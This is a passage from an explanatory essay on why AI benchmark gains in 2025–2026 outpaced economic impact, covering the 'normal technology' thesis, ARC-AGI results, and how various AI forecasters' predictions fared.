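A September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, divides adoption into two steps. People first learn to use the products, and then organizations change their structure and rules, which is slower and harder to predict. Slides by Narayanan list a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for methods, trials of whether a tool helps people for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final stage. On this view, benchmark scores can reach a record in the same year that productivity stays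 flat.

Products lag behind methods partly because they need to be reliable, and some failures appear only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this causes delays, since developers have to wait for such failures to happen and people may not want to be the test subjects.

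New abilities alone can't refute this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither the disappointment over GPT-5 nor a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" should change anyone's view of it. But several other findings would count against it:

- Finished work grows about as fast as AI output, without years of reorganization.
- National productivity jumps within a few years of a jump in ability.
- AI that improves itself also removes obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and slow institutions.
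- AI clearly outperforms trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The first two have not happened. Chen and Stratton found much more code but no clear rise in completed work, and Todd reports no large effects on GDP or employment. Adoption has been somewhat faster than forecasters expected, though. According to Todd, most predicted AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such numbers can mislead because people who have access to a tool may not use it seriously. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

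The prediction about forecasting is the easiest to test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skilled teams with simple tools already extract nearly all the useful information, so AI could match them but not far outperform them. The best bots on Metaculus have recently reached a statistical tie with professional forecasters. The argument will look good if the bots stay level through 2027 and wrong if they take a clear lead.

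The slow economic response so far supports the essay less than it might seem, because its main opponents also expected it. In a joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They disagree about whether and when it will arrive. The guide concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The best evidence that such self-improvement might be starting is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

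In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. Narayanan also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and added, "We're not AI skeptics." That fairly describes their views on AI's eventual importance, but both have long argued that benchmarks exaggerate how useful current systems are.

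### Three explanations from people who expected large progress

Some people who thought AI would eventually transform the economy wondered why it hadn't done more already. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel blamed the models' inability to learn on the job, writing that they "don't get better over time the way a human would". He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. A model may match a new employee on the first day, but it doesn't learn the business over the next six months as the employee does.

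This fits several of the software results. METR's staff fixed some issues in their own code many times faster than outside engineers, which shows how much a newcomer doesn't know. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI helped less in older code repositories, where unwritten knowledge probably matters more. Written notes and longer memory can supply some of that knowledge, so the gap could shrink before models learn the way people do.

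Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, offered a different explanation on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He said models did very well on hard evaluations, but "the economic impact seems to be dramatically behind". He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. One possible cause, he said, was that researchers choose reinforcement learning tasks with the evaluations in mind. He compared the resulting model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but may have a worse career than a talented student who practiced for 100 hours.

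If training for tests were the main problem, success at unfamiliar work should have risen much more slowly than benchmark scores. It has risen by fewer percentage points, but from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the success rate on freelance projects grew by a larger factor than the score on a leading coding benchmark. Training for tests may explain part of the gap, but the models have improved even at work that is very unlike those tests.

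The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy changed his position fastest. In October 2025, also on Patel's podcast, he said that agents had been of little use in writing nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, because its code was unlike most code online. He called much of their output "slop" and expected useful agents to be about a decade away. In January 2026, he reported that he had gone from about 80% manual coding in November to about 80% agent coding in December, but warned that agents still made subtle conceptual mistakes.

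One programmer's impression is weak evidence, because the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was helping them. But the timing fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that early Claude Code users gained much more after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

### ARC-AGI, a skeptic's own test

Chollet meant the ARC puzzles to resist the training that helps models on ordinary benchmarks. After o3 did well on the first version, Chollet and colleagues introduced a harder one in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), on which o3 scored 3%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

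The third version tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of small interactive games by exploring them without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 100% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

Skeptics can point out that the last 30 points came from engineers' work on the scaffold, not from the model. But ARC Prize says the engineers adapted the scaffold to the models, not to the games, so the gain looks more like better elicitation than hints. The standard score also rose by about 70 points in eight months. The choice of scaffold does affect the ranking. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard scaffold, ahead of Astra.

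Chollet had never treated a high score as proof of AGI. In December 2024, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The first version of his ARC-AGI benchmark lasted about five years before a model did well on it, the second less than two years, and the third eight months. Designers can still create such tasks, but models now learn to do them much sooner.

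Milder contamination may have helped. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that a Gemini model's reasoning used the puzzles' color code correctly even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it, so the model's training data probably included ARC puzzles. Knowing the format doesn't solve a new puzzle, but practice on many similar ones could make a model good at ARC without making it equally good at learning other things. That would help explain why Fable 5.2 and Astra fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when Hong tried them on its own work.

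### The optimists' record

By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded five of its 11 forecasts. Only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Ortiz, in *Recursive R&D Atlas*, cites a May 2026 figure from Anthropic that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged into its products. Anthropic uses its own models heavily, so the share at most companies was probably lower.

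Even a correct forecast would have revealed little about economic value, because Demirer and colleagues found that agents raised the amount of code far more than the number of releases. Altman's forecast addressed economic value more directly. He predicted that agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025, but Chen and Stratton's records show no such change. Musk's deadline for AI smarter than any human also passed, and in August 2026 he predicted superhuman AI for all digital work by the end of 2027.

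Todd judges the company leaders less harshly, mainly by measuring how late their predictions were instead of marking each one right or wrong. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Planned Obsolescence (2026) made predictions in mid-January about the length of software tasks AI could complete, and by early March they already looked too low.

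Forecasts about work were more accurate than forecasts about benchmarks. The FrontierMath score was nearly three times what Todd had predicted, while the share of work tasks done with AI was about 1.4 times the usual forecast. Most forecasters were right to expect little change in GDP or employment. The comparison is rough because these forecasts cover different dates, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI's abilities were ahead of its use.

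The *AI 2027* forecasters revised their timeline again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

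METR's estimate for Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change in forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which would put the world five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They were right to take the surprise seriously, but their new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence for that estimate from the public.

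They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which is when the Marcus–Brundage bet comes due. AI could pass eight of the bet's ten tasks without being that capable. Still, even 65% is well below the 91% confidence that would justify Brundage's odds.
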